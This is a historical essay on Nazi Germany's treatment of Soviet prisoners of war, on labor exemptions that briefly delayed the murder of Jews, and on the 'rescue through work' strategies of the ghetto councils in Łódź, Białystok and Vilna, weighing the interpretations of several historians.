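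The officials who wasted these prisoners had behaved as if more would always follow. That was reasonable in September 1941, when a single battle could bring in several hundred thousand men and the army could easily replace those who died. After the defeat at Moscow, the number of new captives fell sharply. Keller explains that the leadership realized it would never again capture so many soldiers and turned to Soviet civilians, whom Sauckel began deporting to Germany in the spring of 1942. Himmler had been counting on Soviet prisoners for his SS enterprises, and in January 1942 he decided to fill the camps with Jews instead.

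New rules of 24 March 1942 removed the restrictions on using Soviet prisoners as workers and gave the needs of the war economy first priority. During 1942 the army dissolved most of the special camps and moved the men into its ordinary prisoner-of-war camps. Quinkert and Blank (2022), in *Dimensionen eines Verbrechens*, the catalogue of a German exhibition on these prisoners, attribute a slight improvement in conditions from mid-1942 to the prisoners' growing importance as workers. Having far fewer people to feed also helped the army improve conditions.

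Accounts differ on whether rations improved in the later years of the war. Keller writes that rations and working conditions kept getting worse until the end. *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war*, by the Saxon memorial foundation Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten, reports repeated increases in rations, though never to the level other prisoners received. Both agree that many Soviet prisoners continued to die. When deaths rose again in 1944, now mainly from tuberculosis, the authorities set up separate camps where incurable Soviet prisoners were to die.

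The totals for the whole war are uncertain too. Keller counts at least 2.6 million dead among 5.3 to 5.7 million prisoners, while the Saxon foundation states that about two-thirds of 5.7 million died, which would be 3.8 million. Most historians put the number of dead at around three million. Keller and two colleagues argued that they had settled the number of prisoners held in the Reich, but Haritonow and Müller (2010) replied in *Die Gesamtzahl sowjetischer Kriegsgefangener* that the total remained an open question.

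### Did the German leadership intend these deaths?

Historians agree that the German army was responsible for the prisoners and broke international law, but they disagree about whether anyone meant the prisoners to die and, if so, when that intention formed.

Christian Streit's *Keine Kameraden* ("No Comrades", 1978), the first major study, concluded that 3.3 million prisoners had died from mistreatment rooted in Nazi ideology and showed how far the army's leaders had cooperated. This shocked many West Germans, who still believed the army had fought a mostly decent war. Kay, in *Empire of Destruction* (2021), counts the prisoners among the groups Germany killed deliberately. He notes that the army took fewer prisoners in 1941 than it had expected, so unexpectedly high numbers cannot explain why it let them starve.

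Christian Gerlach argues in *Kalkulierte Morde* ("Calculated Murders", 1999) that the decisive step came in the autumn of 1941, when German leaders responded to the failing food supply by deciding to starve the prisoners who did not work. In his account, the October ration cut carried out this decision. Deaths peaked after the cut, and also after Hitler ordered that the prisoners be used as workers. That order protected only men who could work, so the timing of the peak is compatible with deliberate killing.

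In *Mass dying or mass persecution?*, Hartmann (2001) gives more weight to poor preparation and broken supply lines. He drew on the diary of a German camp commandant, one of the few contemporary German sources of this kind. Such evidence matters because commandants had a good deal of freedom. Most did little with it, but a few tried to improve conditions, so they were probably not under orders to kill everyone.

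Babette Quinkert combines these explanations. She argues that the German authorities wanted security, food and labor from the occupied territories but could not have all three, and that anti-Bolshevism and racism made the prisoners the obvious group to deprive. Keller takes a similar view of the camps in Germany. He blames the mass death there on conflicts between offices with opposing aims, and finds no settled intention to annihilate the men the army brought to Germany, since the economy needed them.

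Bad logistics can explain some of the deaths near the front, where the army struggled to supply even its own troops, but not so many deaths in Germany. In July 1941 the army was already holding 1.65 million prisoners of war there, most of them French, and feeding them well enough to work. Men captured in the autumn battles arrived close to death, but those transported in the summer also starved, on a ration that German officials set for them in August. The Saxon foundation calls such rations intentional, which seems fair, although the officials who set them may have cared more about saving food than about causing deaths.

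Gerlach's dating fits the evidence best. No known order from before October 1941 called for starving the prisoners as a whole, and the army planned to use many of them as workers. Until then, army leaders had refused the prisoners the food and shelter they gave to others and accepted the resulting deaths. From October they cut the rations of prisoners who did not work, and in November Wagner told his colleagues that these prisoners had to die. This was a decision to kill, even though the same leaders wanted the labor of every prisoner still able to work.

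## How German work exemptions delayed the murder of Jews and why they ended

From November 1941 the German army starved Soviet prisoners who did not work and fed those who did, though inadequately. For Jews, work only delayed their murder. German units had been shooting Jews in the occupied Soviet territories since the summer of 1941, and in December the SS began gassing Polish Jews. Labor offices, firms and army workshops kept some Jews alive by certifying that the war economy needed them. But the certificates expired, and the Germans usually issued fewer at each renewal.

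### A civil measure

Wolf Gruner's chapter in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum volume on forced and slave labor traces the forced labor of Jews to the ordinary labor offices rather than the SS. Until 1938 the regime mainly tried to drive Jews out of Germany, but it also took their livelihoods, and many who stayed came to depend on public relief. In September 1938 the Vienna labor office began conscripting Jews on relief. In December the national labor administration did the same throughout the Reich, because the state had "no interest" in supporting Jews who could work. By the summer of 1941 nearly 60,000 German and Austrian Jews were working in segregated gangs. Siemens employed some of them, and many town councils used them to build roads and collect garbage.

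The SS was initially in charge of Jewish labor in the General Government. It paid no wages, so the workers' families soon became destitute. Meanwhile, Poles were leaving for jobs in Germany and employers were running short of workers. In 1940 the SS handed responsibility for Jewish labor to the labor department, which set Jewish wages at 80 percent of Polish wages.

Gruner objects that historians have treated forced labor as an SS measure and a brief stage before extermination. His evidence supports him, at least for the years before 1942. Labor offices wanted to save relief money and fill vacancies, so for a time Jews had some value to the civil authorities, though this gave them no right to stay. In February 1941 the labor ministry and Arthur Greiser, who governed the annexed Polish region called the Warthegau, proposed sending 70,000 Jews to work in Germany. Hitler refused at once because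 he wanted Germany free of Jews.

### Lithuania and Latvia, 1941

Karl Jäger commanded Einsatzkommando 3, a police unit that shot more than 130,000 people in five months, most of them Lithuanian Jews. In his summary of 1 December 1941, which Yad Vashem publishes as *Extract From a Report by Karl Jaeger, Commander Of Einsatzkommando 3* (1941), he declared that the only Jews left in Lithuania were workers and their families, about 15,000 in Kaunas, 15,000 in Vilnius and 4,500 in Šiauliai. He had wanted to kill them too, but the civil administration and the army objected sharply and forbade it. A fuller version, *The Jager Report* (1941), includes his proposal to sterilize the workers so that they could not have children, and to kill any Jewish woman who became pregnant anyway.

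Hinrich Lohse headed the civil administration as Reich commissar for Ostland, which covered the Baltic countries and part of Belarus. He had stopped the shootings in the Latvian port of Liepāja because he considered the way they were carried out irresponsible, though he did not object to the murders in principle. On 15 November, in the first letter of *Exchange Of Letters Between Reichskommissar Lohse and the Ministry For The Eastern Territories* (1941), he asked the eastern ministry in Berlin whether he was supposed to liquidate all Jews regardless of age, sex and economic needs. He called the removal of the Jews a most important task but wanted it to fit the requirements of war production.

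In early December, before Berlin replied, Lohse told the police to spare skilled Jews who had no local substitute, in the order published as *Lohse Orders Halt to Killing of Jewish Skilled Workers* (1941). The army had complained that the shootings were taking skilled men it could not replace from its arms plants and repair shops. Lohse's district officials would help decide who was irreplaceable. He also wanted local people trained as quickly as possible, so a Jewish mechanic's protection would end once a Latvian or Lithuanian had learned his job.

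On 18 December the ministry answered that, in principle, economic considerations should play no part. It told Lohse to take any further questions to the higher SS and police leader, Himmler's senior representative in the region. Nevertheless, most of the Jews whom Jäger had wanted to shoot were still alive a year later. The ministry had left the application of its principle to local bargaining, in which the army and Lohse's officials still had some influence.

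Elsewhere in the occupied Soviet territories, Jewish workers had less protection. Bloxham, in *Jewish Slave Labour and its Relationship to the ‘Final Solution’*, contrasts the Baltic countries with Belarus, where the Germans had less use for Jewish labor. In Ukraine, however, Jews did almost all the skilled manual work, and killing them would seriously damage the economy, according to an army report of December 1941 quoted in *Macht Arbeit Frei?*, Mędykowski's (2018) study of Jewish forced labor in the General Government. But Erich Koch, the civil governor of Ukraine, left Jewish matters to the police, and no powerful office fought the police to keep skilled Jews, though they were as useful there as in Kaunas. The police stepped up the killing in the summer of 1942.

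### How the certificates worked

The paperwork was most elaborate in the General Government. Mędykowski describes it for Galicia, the district around Lwów that Germany added to the General Government in 1941. That September the labor offices opened special branches for Jews, run by Germans but staffed mostly by Jews. These branches registered everyone liable for forced labor and issued cards that served as both work certificates and identity papers. Any firm or office that wanted Jewish workers had to apply to the branches.

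On 13 March 1942, just before the first deportation from Lwów to the death camp at Bełżec, the authorities introduced new cards with a photograph and an official stamp. Each holder also received an armband showing the letter A inside a Star of David and the card's number, which made the armband harder to lend or forge. About 50,000 people, half the Jews of Lwów, received these papers and could also obtain permits protecting members of their households.

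Each town decided in its own way who was essential. In Stanisławów, also in Galicia, a committee led by the local Gestapo chief examined people and put them in three classes. Class A was for healthy young men and craftsmen who worked for the Germans. The committee sent some of class B to labor camps, and the rest of class B and everyone in class C to Bełżec.

In Warsaw, when deportations to Treblinka began on 22 July 1942, the Germans exempted employees of German offices and firms, the staff and police of the Jewish council, and hospital workers. They also promised barracks housing to other Jews who were fit for work. Wives and children of exempt workers could stay, but not their parents or siblings. Taken literally, these rules would have spared a large part of the ghetto. But Mędykowski points out that people who presented their papers could not be sure the Germans would honor them. The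 ghetto held more than 350,000 people in July. In October, the German district governor counted about 35,000, almost all of them factory workers.

The authorities could reduce the number of protected Jews at any time by canceling the old papers. In Lublin, two weeks after deportations began in March 1942, a work certificate stamped by the security police no longer protected its holder, who now needed a new "J" card. In Galicia, the SS and police took over from the labor offices in mid-1942 and began restamping the cards. Workers in Lwów's municipal workshops, who made army uniforms, had brought their own sewing machines, tools or money to get their jobs. In August the police did not stamp their certificates, and in October the Gestapo killed about 500 of these workers. The police also canceled the household stamps that had protected relatives.

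Mędykowski thinks these exchanges were meant to confuse people and prevent forgery, which was common. Fritz Katzmann, the SS and police leader in Galicia, complained that his men had caught Jews carrying ten or twenty certificates. Workers also needed their employer's backing again for each exchange, and some employers profited from this. The German firm Schwarz & Co. required applicants to bring a sewing machine or a large sum of money. Jewish councils and aid committees opened their own workshops so that more people could get papers.

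The first deportation from a ghetto generally spared 10 to 30 percent of the inhabitants, although in small places without factories the police usually killed everyone. In Częstochowa about 6,000 of 42,000 people remained. Mędykowski argues that the Germans deported productive people too. Some had worked at home or in unregistered shops and had no certificate to show. Others had kept house so that someone else could go to work.

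### The army's protest and Himmler's answer

On 22 June 1942 the heads of the civil departments met Friedrich-Wilhelm Krüger, the higher SS and police leader for the General Government. Max Frauendorfer, who ran the labor department, told him that no Polish specialists were left and that he now depended entirely on Jews. The head of the agriculture department wanted field workers for Galicia, where 1,800 large farms needed 30,000 to 40,000 people. Krüger agreed to provide Jews if they were strictly supervised.

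Frauendorfer added that he did not want to exempt Jews from the SS operations, only to use their labor while the war lasted. He may have worded it this way to avoid a fight he could not win. Three days later he told his labor offices to place Jews in jobs only after consulting the police.

Mędykowski argues that only the SS wanted to destroy the Jews completely and that every other German organization was opposed or neutral. This seems too generous, since he himself reports that Josef Bühler, who represented the General Government at the Wannsee conference, asked for the murders to begin in that territory, partly because most of its Jews were supposedly unfit for work. Gerlach (2016) explains such officials better in *Forced labor, German violence and Jews*. He argues that the need for labor held the murders back while other economic pressures, including food and housing, encouraged them.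 The same department could therefore want to keep a Jewish tailor for his work and to be rid of his parents and children.

In mid-July, Krüger canceled all agreements with the army about Jewish workers. On 19 July, in the order published as *Himmler Orders the Completion of the “Final Solution”* (1942), Himmler set 31 December as the deadline for removing the Jews of the General Government. After that date, Jews could remain only in collection camps in Warsaw, Kraków, Częstochowa, Radom and Lublin.

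The economic damage was immediate. The value of goods leaving the Warsaw ghetto fell from more than 15 million złoty in July to 1.9 million in August and 1.1 million in September. At least 3,000 of Warsaw's roughly 3,500 industrial knitting workers had been Jews.

In September, General Kurt von Gienanth, the army's territorial commander in the General Government, protested to the armed forces high command. His memorandum, published under the spelling "von Ginant" as *The Removal of the Jews From Industrial Production*, is the fullest surviving statement of the economic case for delay. Just over a million people worked in the territory's industry, and 300,000 of them were Jews, including about 100,000 skilled workers. Private firms employed 22,700 people to repair uniforms, of whom 22,000 were Jews. One workshop of 168 Jews made the metal parts needed for all harness production in the General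 Government and Ukraine, and for some in the Reich. Without Jewish workers, repair shops would return about 2,500 fewer vehicles to service each month.

Earlier German orders had created much of this dependence on Jewish workers by telling employers to replace Poles and Ukrainians with Jews so that the Poles and Ukrainians could go to the Reich. Gienanth calculated that he could replace some of the unskilled Jews if the labor authorities gave up their claim to 140,000 Poles. Training new skilled workers would take months, and in some cases more than a year. He therefore asked for Jews to be removed gradually, as substitutes became available. Like Frauendorfer, he did not oppose the final goal and proposed to eliminate Jews from work as fast as military production allowed.

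Himmler replied on 9 October, in the letter published as *Jewish Labor during the Holocaust* (1942). He dismissed tailors, furriers and shoemakers as "so-called" armament workers. The SS would put them in concentration camps in Warsaw and Lublin and deliver the clothing itself. He threatened anyone who used the needs of the war as an excuse to protect Jews or his own business. Jews in what he considered real war industries, such as arms and vehicle plants, could stay for now, but in separate factory halls. The SS would then combine the halls into closed camp enterprises and gradually replace the Jews with Poles. He wrote that the Jews there were also "some day to disappear", as Hitler wished.

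Himmler's answer was partly economic. He promised the army its uniforms and accepted that it still needed some of its Jewish workers. But he could not say where their replacements would come from, since the Reich was taking Polish workers as fast as it could. His plan mainly gave him control over the Jews, because employers would need his permission to keep them once they lived in his camps.

His statisticians counted 297,514 Jews of all ages left in the General Government at the end of 1942, slightly fewer than Gienanth had counted in industry alone a few months earlier. Both numbers are rough, and the statisticians missed people in hiding, but the two counts could hardly both be close to right unless the Germans had killed many workers.

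### From ghettos to SS camps

When Himmler visited Warsaw on 9 January 1943, he found 35,000 to 40,000 Jews still there. *Annihilation Instead of Forced Labor*, a chapter in Andrej Angrick and Peter Klein's history of the murder of the Jews in Riga, describes how Himmler gave the local armaments chief until 15 February to move the Jewish workers to camps in the Lublin district. When this proved impossible, he declared that the city had a concentration camp. The camp at first existed mostly on paper, but the declaration was enough to put the workers under the SS.

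In Riga, where about 13,000 Jews remained, the civil administration still assigned workers to employers in early 1943. The police began to interfere, and would not let one peat works house its Jewish workers on site because it had allowed them to rest over Easter. On 21 June Himmler ordered all Jews in Ostland into concentration camps and banned them from working outside the camps starting in August. He wanted as many of the men as possible to dig oil shale, and had "unneeded" people sent to the east, a common SS euphemism for murder.

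Rudolf Lange, the head of the security police in Latvia, then asked for work sites that could hold at least 1,000 people each, which few small employers could provide. The police had already broken up some 160 work details. But even Lange had to make deals: when his men tried to take six Jews from Kopperschmidt & Söhne, a firm that worked for the army, it ended up with 21 Jewish workers.

The Lublin district came closest to what Himmler had described in October 1942. In early 1943, two large makers of army clothing, Többens and Schultz, began moving workers and machines from the Warsaw ghetto to camps at Poniatowa and Trawniki. The SS also founded its own company, Ostindustrie, to profit from Jewish labor. Many prisoners thought working for the army would protect them.

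On 3 and 4 November 1943, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the district, most of them at Majdanek, Poniatowa and Trawniki, in an operation the SS called Harvest Festival. The SS had no trained workers ready to replace them, and Ostindustrie lost most of its workforce and soon closed.

Historians usually link the timing to Jewish revolts. Jews had fought the Germans in the Warsaw ghetto that spring, at Treblinka and in Białystok in August, and at Sobibór, in the Lublin district itself, in October. Himmler seems to have concluded that tens of thousands of Jews in a few large camps were a danger. In the terms used earlier, *G*, what the rulers believed they gained from the deaths, now exceeded the value of all the work they would lose. Moving the workers into large camps had contributed to this by taking them out of the control of most other offices and making them look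 more threatening to the one that held them.

### Where Jewish labor lasted longer

The November shootings did not reach the munitions plants of the neighboring Radom district. One of these, a steel and munitions works at Starachowice belonging to the Hermann Göring concern, used Jewish prisoners. Christopher Browning reconstructed the history of its camps in *Remembering Survival* (2010) from the accounts of 292 survivors. When the Germans cleared the local ghetto in October 1942, they sent nearly 4,000 people to Treblinka and kept about 1,600 for the factories. Many of those kept had paid bribes for work cards.

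The plant needed workers, but its guards still killed prisoners. In the first winter, during a typhus epidemic, the head of factory security had sick prisoners shot. He left in the spring of 1943, and the killings became less frequent. By then, most of the ghettos that could have supplied replacements were gone. The camps operated until July 1944, when the Red Army was approaching and the SS sent the prisoners to Auschwitz.

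These workers made ammunition, which even Himmler accepted as real war work, and they had a powerful employer. Krüger's order of October 1942 restricted the Jews of the Warsaw and Lublin districts to a few listed places but exempted arms workers in closed camps. The uniform makers of Poniatowa arguably did work just as necessary to an army facing another Russian winter, but Himmler had refused to count it as armament work.

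In Upper Silesia the sponsor was himself an SS officer, Albrecht Schmelt, whom Himmler had put in charge of Jewish labor there in 1940. Schmelt hired Jews out to firms, first to build highways and then to work in industry. Peter Hayes sees this as the model for the later SS practice of leasing prisoners. Schmelt's office made money from the workers, and the region's heavy industry wanted more of them. In 1942 his staff took able-bodied men off trains carrying Jews from western Europe to Auschwitz, and at the start of 1943 his camps held about 50,000 Jews. But the camps did not protect the workers' relatives, most of whom were deported to Auschwitz, and his staff sent prisoners there too when they could no longer work.

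Substitute workers mattered most inside Germany. Two million foreigners were already working there in the autumn of 1941, and Gruner writes that Nazi leaders saw no economic reason to delay deporting fewer than 60,000 Jewish workers. Local labor shortages still delayed the deportation of some. In Berlin, where much of the war industry was concentrated, the Gestapo and the labor office agreed to postpone deporting most of the Jewish workers. On 27 February 1943 the Gestapo took them from their factories, and more than 12,000 Jews were deported. Only those with non-Jewish spouses could stay.

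Jews did not always need to be highly skilled to get an exemption. In Galicia the Germans gave special papers to Jewish rag collectors, who gathered scrap for recycling, and let them travel freely through the district while trains were taking other Jews to Bełżec. The war economy was short of raw materials, and apparently nobody else was doing this work.

Repair shops and clothing works near the front were valuable because they could supply the troops faster than factories in Germany. This helped their Jewish workers in the Baltic countries and, for a time, in Galicia. But as the front moved west, the workshops lost this value, and the SS killed the prisoners or marched and shipped them away. Upper Silesia, by contrast, remained well behind the lines until January 1945. By then the SS had dissolved Schmelt's organization and transferred many of its camps to the Gross-Rosen concentration camp.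 In some of these camps, Jewish prisoners were still alive when Soviet troops arrived in May.

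## Ghetto councils that tried to save lives through work

A work certificate protected one person, and sometimes a family, until the Germans canceled it. Some Jewish councils tried to protect whole ghettos by making them too useful to destroy. Trebacz (2025) calls this tactic "rescue through work" and finds it in Białystok, Łódź and Vilna (today Vilnius). The tactic depended on Germans who wanted what a ghetto could produce. In 1940 and 1941, such Germans were prevailing over those who disagreed in occupied Poland.

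### German managers for and against starvation

In *The Origins of the Final Solution*, Browning (2004) divides the officials who ran the Polish ghettos into "productionists", who wanted the inhabitants to earn their own food, and "attritionists", who were content to let them die off.

The Germans sealed the Łódź ghetto in the spring of 1940 as a temporary measure. They meant to make its inhabitants trade their last valuables for food and then expel them in August. The expulsion never took place, and by the end of August 70 percent of the inhabitants could no longer buy food. Alexander Palfinger, a ghetto official, thought the Jews were hiding gold and would surrender it only when desperate. Food deliveries stopped for some days, but no gold appeared. His superior Hans Biebow, a coffee importer from Bremen, concluded that the ghetto needed contracts, machines and start-up money. He obtained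 a loan of 3 million marks from a company that sold confiscated Jewish property, and the Jewish council had to repay it at 4.5 percent interest. On 18 October 1940 the Łódź authorities agreed to keep the ghetto and make it support itself.

Palfinger called the rapid dying out of the Jews "a matter of total indifference, if not to say desirable". He left for Warsaw, where the Germans sealed the ghetto in November, and took over the office that controlled the ghetto's trade with the outside. This office supplied only 5 to 10 percent of the food and goods the ghetto needed.

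In early 1941 the economist Rudolf Gater reported on the Warsaw ghetto for Hans Frank, who ruled the General Government. Gater found that the closed ghetto consumed more than it produced. Once the ghetto's savings ran out, the Germans could subsidize it, let people starve, put them to work or reopen it to trade. Nobody wanted to pay a subsidy, and health officials opposed reopening, which left work or starvation. Gater calculated that 60,000 Jews producing for outside customers could pay for a minimum of food. Palfinger, one of the ghetto's German managers, replied that the owner of a work animal feeds it according to its output. Frank sided with the economists in April, and in May new managers replaced Palfinger and his superior.

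The policy of production prevailed partly because Berlin had kept postponing the expulsion of the Jews and had not yet ordered their murder, so local officials had to do something with them. Starvation risked spreading typhus beyond the walls, and the district governor complained that corpses in the streets made a bad impression. In Browning's account, the managers saw the ghetto as a warehouse that should pay its own way until someone removed its contents. They were trying to cover *C*, the cost of upkeep, and most saw no advantage in the inhabitants' deaths for the time being.

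The change came too late for many people in Warsaw. Monthly deaths rose from just over 1,000 in February 1941 to more than 5,500 in both July and August. In September the ghetto had 36,000 registered workers and nearly 70,000 people registered as unemployed. Its recorded exports almost quadrupled between January and June 1942, but the deportations to Treblinka began in July.

### What the councils assumed

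Chaim Rumkowski, a businessman, headed the council in Łódź. Efraim Barasz, an engineer, ran the one in Białystok, although a rabbi was formally its chairman. In Vilna, Jacob Gens, the chief of the Jewish police, became head of the ghetto in July 1942.

All three men reasoned in roughly the same way. They believed that the Germans needed the goods Jews made and would therefore feed the workers and let them live. They also thought that Germany might lose the war, so every month of delay brought liberation closer. *The Ghettos* (2020), a teaching text from Echoes & Reflections, attributes this last hope to Rumkowski.

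This reasoning was sensible, but each step had a weakness. The Germans who wanted the goods might not be the ones who decided whether the ghetto survived. Arguing that workers should be fed did nothing to protect children, the old or the sick, and made them look like a burden. And if the Germans were losing the war, they might kill their captives before retreating.

### Łódź: work without enough food

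In April 1940, Chaim Rumkowski asked the Germans to let him organize all labor in the Lodz ghetto and pay for food with the proceeds. They adopted the idea that autumn. He told his council in February 1941 that his main slogan was work for the greatest possible number (German History in Documents and Images, *Chaim Rumkowski and the Deportation of Children from the Lodz Ghetto (1942)*). About 40,000 people had jobs by that summer, 53,000 a year later and 80,000 in the spring of 1943, when workers made up almost the entire remaining population. Income from their labor rose from 3.3 million marks in 1941 to an estimated 19 million in 1942.

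Work did not bring the ghetto enough food. In November 1940 officials approved rations at the level of prison fare, provided that nobody else in the city got less. An auditor later found that the Jews were being fed on 23 pfennigs a day, at most half the cost of prison fare. Wholesalers refused to deliver even goods that were not scarce. In June 1941 regional officials promised workers the same rations as Poles, but did not provide them. In March 1942 Biebow wrote that workers were collapsing at work. A year later he asked again for Polish rations, and the mayor held out little hope because Arthur Greiser, the regional governor, had repeatedly refused on principle to feed the Jews better. Biebow meanwhile lengthened the working week from 54 hours to 72. More than 40,000 people died in the ghetto during its existence, mostly of hunger and disease.

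Browning argues that the managers had every reason to feed their workers and that the starvation rations continued in spite of the managers. This seems true of Biebow, who wanted output and kept asking for food. But the offices that controlled the food gained nothing from the ghetto's output and put every other group in the city first.

Work also failed to protect families. Between January and May 1942 the Germans sent about 55,000 people from Łódź to the Chełmno death camp, many of them named on lists that Rumkowski's officials drew up. On 1 and 2 September the police emptied the ghetto's hospitals of 2,000 patients, 400 of them children, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Germans then demanded 20,000 more people, including every child under ten and everyone over 65.

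On 4 September Rumkowski asked a crowd of parents to give up their children. He said that if the council refused, the Germans would carry out the order themselves and take others too. He had tried to save the nine-year-olds and failed. He also proposed handing over people with tuberculosis, hoping to save healthy people in their place.

Oskar Singer, who recorded events in the ghetto, described families besieging the registration office to change their recorded ages. Some had earlier registered a child as older so that it could work and receive soup, or as younger so that it could receive milk. Those false ages could now get the child killed. The Jewish police were to carry out the deportation, but the Gestapo began its own roundup without waiting for the registers. Appearance and fitness for work then decided who went, according to *Our Objective is Labor*, an exhibition text by Wirtualne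 Muzeum Dziedzictwo Żydów Łódzkich, a museum of the city's Jewish heritage. An entry in the ghetto's own chronicle, reproduced in Almeida Theatre's *The Chronicle*, gives the number taken as about 15,000.

Rumkowski had cooperated partly to keep control over who was deported, but he soon lost it. His cooperation may have helped keep the number of deportees below 20,000, but there is no way to tell. After September the Germans did not deport people from Łódź on this scale again until the summer of 1944.

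### Białystok: useful to the wrong Germans

In the first weeks of the occupation, German police killed nearly 7,000 Jews in Białystok. Bender (2012), in *The Jews of Białystok under the Occupation in World War II*, counts 43,000 people in the ghetto when it closed on 1 August 1941. Barasz set up factories, and the German army ordered boots from them late that year. In March 1942 the council exhibited 500 ghetto products outside the fence, which brought a rush of new orders. Vegetable gardens, smuggling and careful distribution of food prevented starvation. In June Barasz told his colleagues he was sure they would bring the ghetto "through to a happy end" (minutes published by Yad Vashem as *Celebration Session on the First Anniversary of the Establishment of the Judenrat*).

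His council resisted some German attempts to separate workers from everyone else. It rejected Gestapo proposals for a separate ghetto for Jews without work and for barracks outside the city for small children and the old, according to a wartime report from the secret archive of the Warsaw ghetto, published by the Jewish Historical Institute. But the council could be hard on outsiders. In April 1942, when the Gestapo objected to refugees arriving from smaller towns, one council member wanted to send a group of them back as a warning to others, according to the minutes in Jewish Virtual Library's *Bialystok Ghetto*.

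Barasz was right that local Germans wanted to keep the ghetto. The Reich Security Main Office ordered its destruction in October 1942, but it still existed in February 1943, when the Germans deported 10,000 people to Auschwitz and Treblinka. Barasz learned beforehand that they planned to use the council's lists to find the unemployed. The Germans kept their promise to spare workers and families who were hiding in the factories.

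Bender writes that the Jewish police refused to help with this roundup and that the whole ghetto hid. Kornacki, in the Polish article *Życie i śmierć w getcie białostockim 1941–1943*, writes that Barasz and the police had to take part in finding victims. Either way, the Germans used informers, whom they exempted from deportation, and took about as many people as their railway timetable had provided for.

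A week later the deputy commander of the local security police ruled out further deportations. According to notes of the meeting, a copy of which reached Barasz, an estimated 30,000 Jews would remain until the end of the war. But the plan needed approval from Berlin, and Himmler decided to close the ghetto because he wanted the factories for the SS company Ostindustrie and feared an uprising. Local officials opposed the closure, so he gave the task to Odilo Globocnik, the SS commander who had run the murder of Jews from his headquarters in Lublin.

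The Gestapo told Barasz on the evening of 15 August 1943 that everyone would move to Lublin the next morning, with the machines. He did not warn the Jewish underground, although he had promised its leader he would. About 20,000 of the 30,000 inhabitants had gone to the assembly points by noon, while the underground fought for a few hours and lost. The SS sent 12,000 to 13,000 people to labor camps around Lublin, where it shot many of them that November. Most of the others went to Treblinka or Auschwitz.

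Bender concludes that Barasz was an honest man who wrongly assumed that the Germans would act rationally. That explanation is incomplete, because the army and the local police behaved much as he had predicted. His mistake was to think they could protect the ghetto from Himmler. His success may have made the ghetto more attractive to the SS, which hoped to take over the factories.

### Vilna: choosing who would die

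Gens knew early that deportation meant death. Yad Vashem's *Responses to the Mass Murder of Jews in Vilna and Rescue Efforts* reports that at the start of September 1941 six wounded women returned from Ponary, the forest where the Germans were shooting Vilna's Jews, and told him what they had seen. That autumn he persuaded the Gestapo to let his police round up the victims because he feared the Germans would kill more people if they did it themselves. vilna.co.il's *Jacob Gens* reports that the ghetto's rabbis told him he was breaking Jewish law. The traditional rule forbids a community to hand over one of its members to be killed to save the rest, unless the enemy has named that person. Gens believed the law allowed him to sacrifice some people to save others.

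A year later the security police ordered Gens to reduce the ghetto at Oszmiana, a town with about 4,000 Jews. They wanted at least 1,500 people, starting with families with many children and women who had lost their husbands. Gens described the bargaining to Vilna's Jewish leaders on 27 October 1942, according to the minutes in Jewish Virtual Library's *Gens Tells Vilna Jewish Leadership About Aktion in Oszmiana*. His men reported that the women were now working and that there were no large families. The demand fell to 800 and then to 600. In the end the Jewish police handed over 406 old people, whom the Germans shot on 23 October, according to Yad Vashem's *Murder story of Oszmiana Jews at the Former Uglejewo (Ogleiba) Farm*.

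Gens told the meeting that it was his duty to soil his hands. The Germans had just shot every Jew in two other small towns, where no Jewish police had been present, and Gens regretted that his men had not been there.

Handing over 406 people saved lives only if the Germans would otherwise have taken more and those who remained outlived the occupation. Gens could influence the first condition by bargaining. His comparison with the other two towns does not prove that he did, because the Germans may have decided from the start to kill everyone there. He also told the story while asking his listeners for moral support. Still, the drop from 1,500 to 406 suggests that he gained something. He had no control over the second condition. In April 1943 the Germans shot about 4,000 Jews from the region's small ghettos at Ponary. They shot Gens on 14 September and closed the Vilna ghetto a few days later,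 sending those they considered fit to camps in Estonia and Latvia. More than 96 percent of Vilna's Jews died, according to Until Our Last Breath's *Life in the Vilna Ghetto*.

People in the ghetto understood that they were living at the expense of others. One Vilna diarist, in an entry published by the Jewish Virtual Library, wrote that they had bought their lives "with the death of tens of thousands" and must now go on to the end. A council that offered work in exchange for survival had to keep separating people who were useful as workers from those who were not. Gens and Rumkowski chose victims. Barasz mostly avoided doing so, but the employment lists he kept for the Germans could serve the same purpose.

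### Łódź and the Soviet halt of 1944

By the summer of 1944 Łódź was the last large ghetto in Poland, with some 68,000 Jews still in it. Rumkowski's hope of outlasting the Germans looked more realistic than it had two years earlier. Soviet troops reached the Vistula, roughly 130 kilometers away, at the end of July, but the front stopped there. In August the Germans deported more than 65,000 of the ghetto's Jews to Auschwitz and murdered most of them, including Rumkowski. The Red Army took Łódź on 19 January 1945.

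*Fathers and Mothers, Give Me Your Children*, a British remembrance text from 70 Voices, says the strategy "almost worked". It could have worked only if the Red Army had kept advancing in August 1944. Soviet troops had covered hundreds of kilometers in five weeks, outrun their supplies and faced a German armored counterattack near Warsaw. Historians still argue about whether Stalin could have taken Warsaw that month, and Łódź was much farther west. In January 1945 Soviet troops got from the Vistula to Łódź in less than a week, but only after months of preparation.

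The Germans would also have had to leave the Jews where they were. Himmler had decided in the spring to close the Łódź ghetto, and trains took about 7,000 people to Chełmno between late June and mid-July. In July, as Soviet troops approached Kaunas, the SS sent most of the city's remaining Jews to camps farther west and burned the buildings where others were hiding. The August deportations from Łódź took about three weeks. Soviet troops would have had to reach the city within days of the first train to save most of the inhabitants. If they had taken two weeks, they might have saved a minority.

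The Germans kept several hundred Jews in Łódź to clear the ghetto, and in January 1945 had mass graves dug for them. The prisoners hid, and Soviet troops arrived before the Germans could find them.

The delay also saved some of the people deported in August, because they reached Auschwitz when German industry was desperate for workers and the war had only nine months left. Estimates of survivors from the Łódź ghetto range from about 5,000 to 12,000, out of more than 200,000 people who had passed through it. Many of the survivors had passed the selection at Auschwitz and worked in other camps. Even if the Red Army had freed all 68,000 people in August, Rumkowski would still have helped to deport the children in 1942.

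### How historians have judged the councils

Raul Hilberg, in *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), treated the councils as part of the German administrative machine. He thought they were following a habit of petitioning and complying that had helped Jews survive earlier persecutors but was disastrous against the Nazis. Critics, including the Israeli historian Yehuda Bauer, objected that Hilberg relied mainly on German documents, in which Jews appear mostly when they are carrying out orders. Habit also does not explain Barasz well, because he had more recent evidence to go on. His ghetto had been mostly quiet for a year while it filled German orders.

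In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), Hannah Arendt argued that without Jewish leaders and organizations there would have been chaos and misery, but far fewer deaths. Critics usually reply that in the occupied Soviet territories German units shot hundreds of thousands of Jews before councils had time to do much. The police killings in Białystok in July 1941 fit this pattern.

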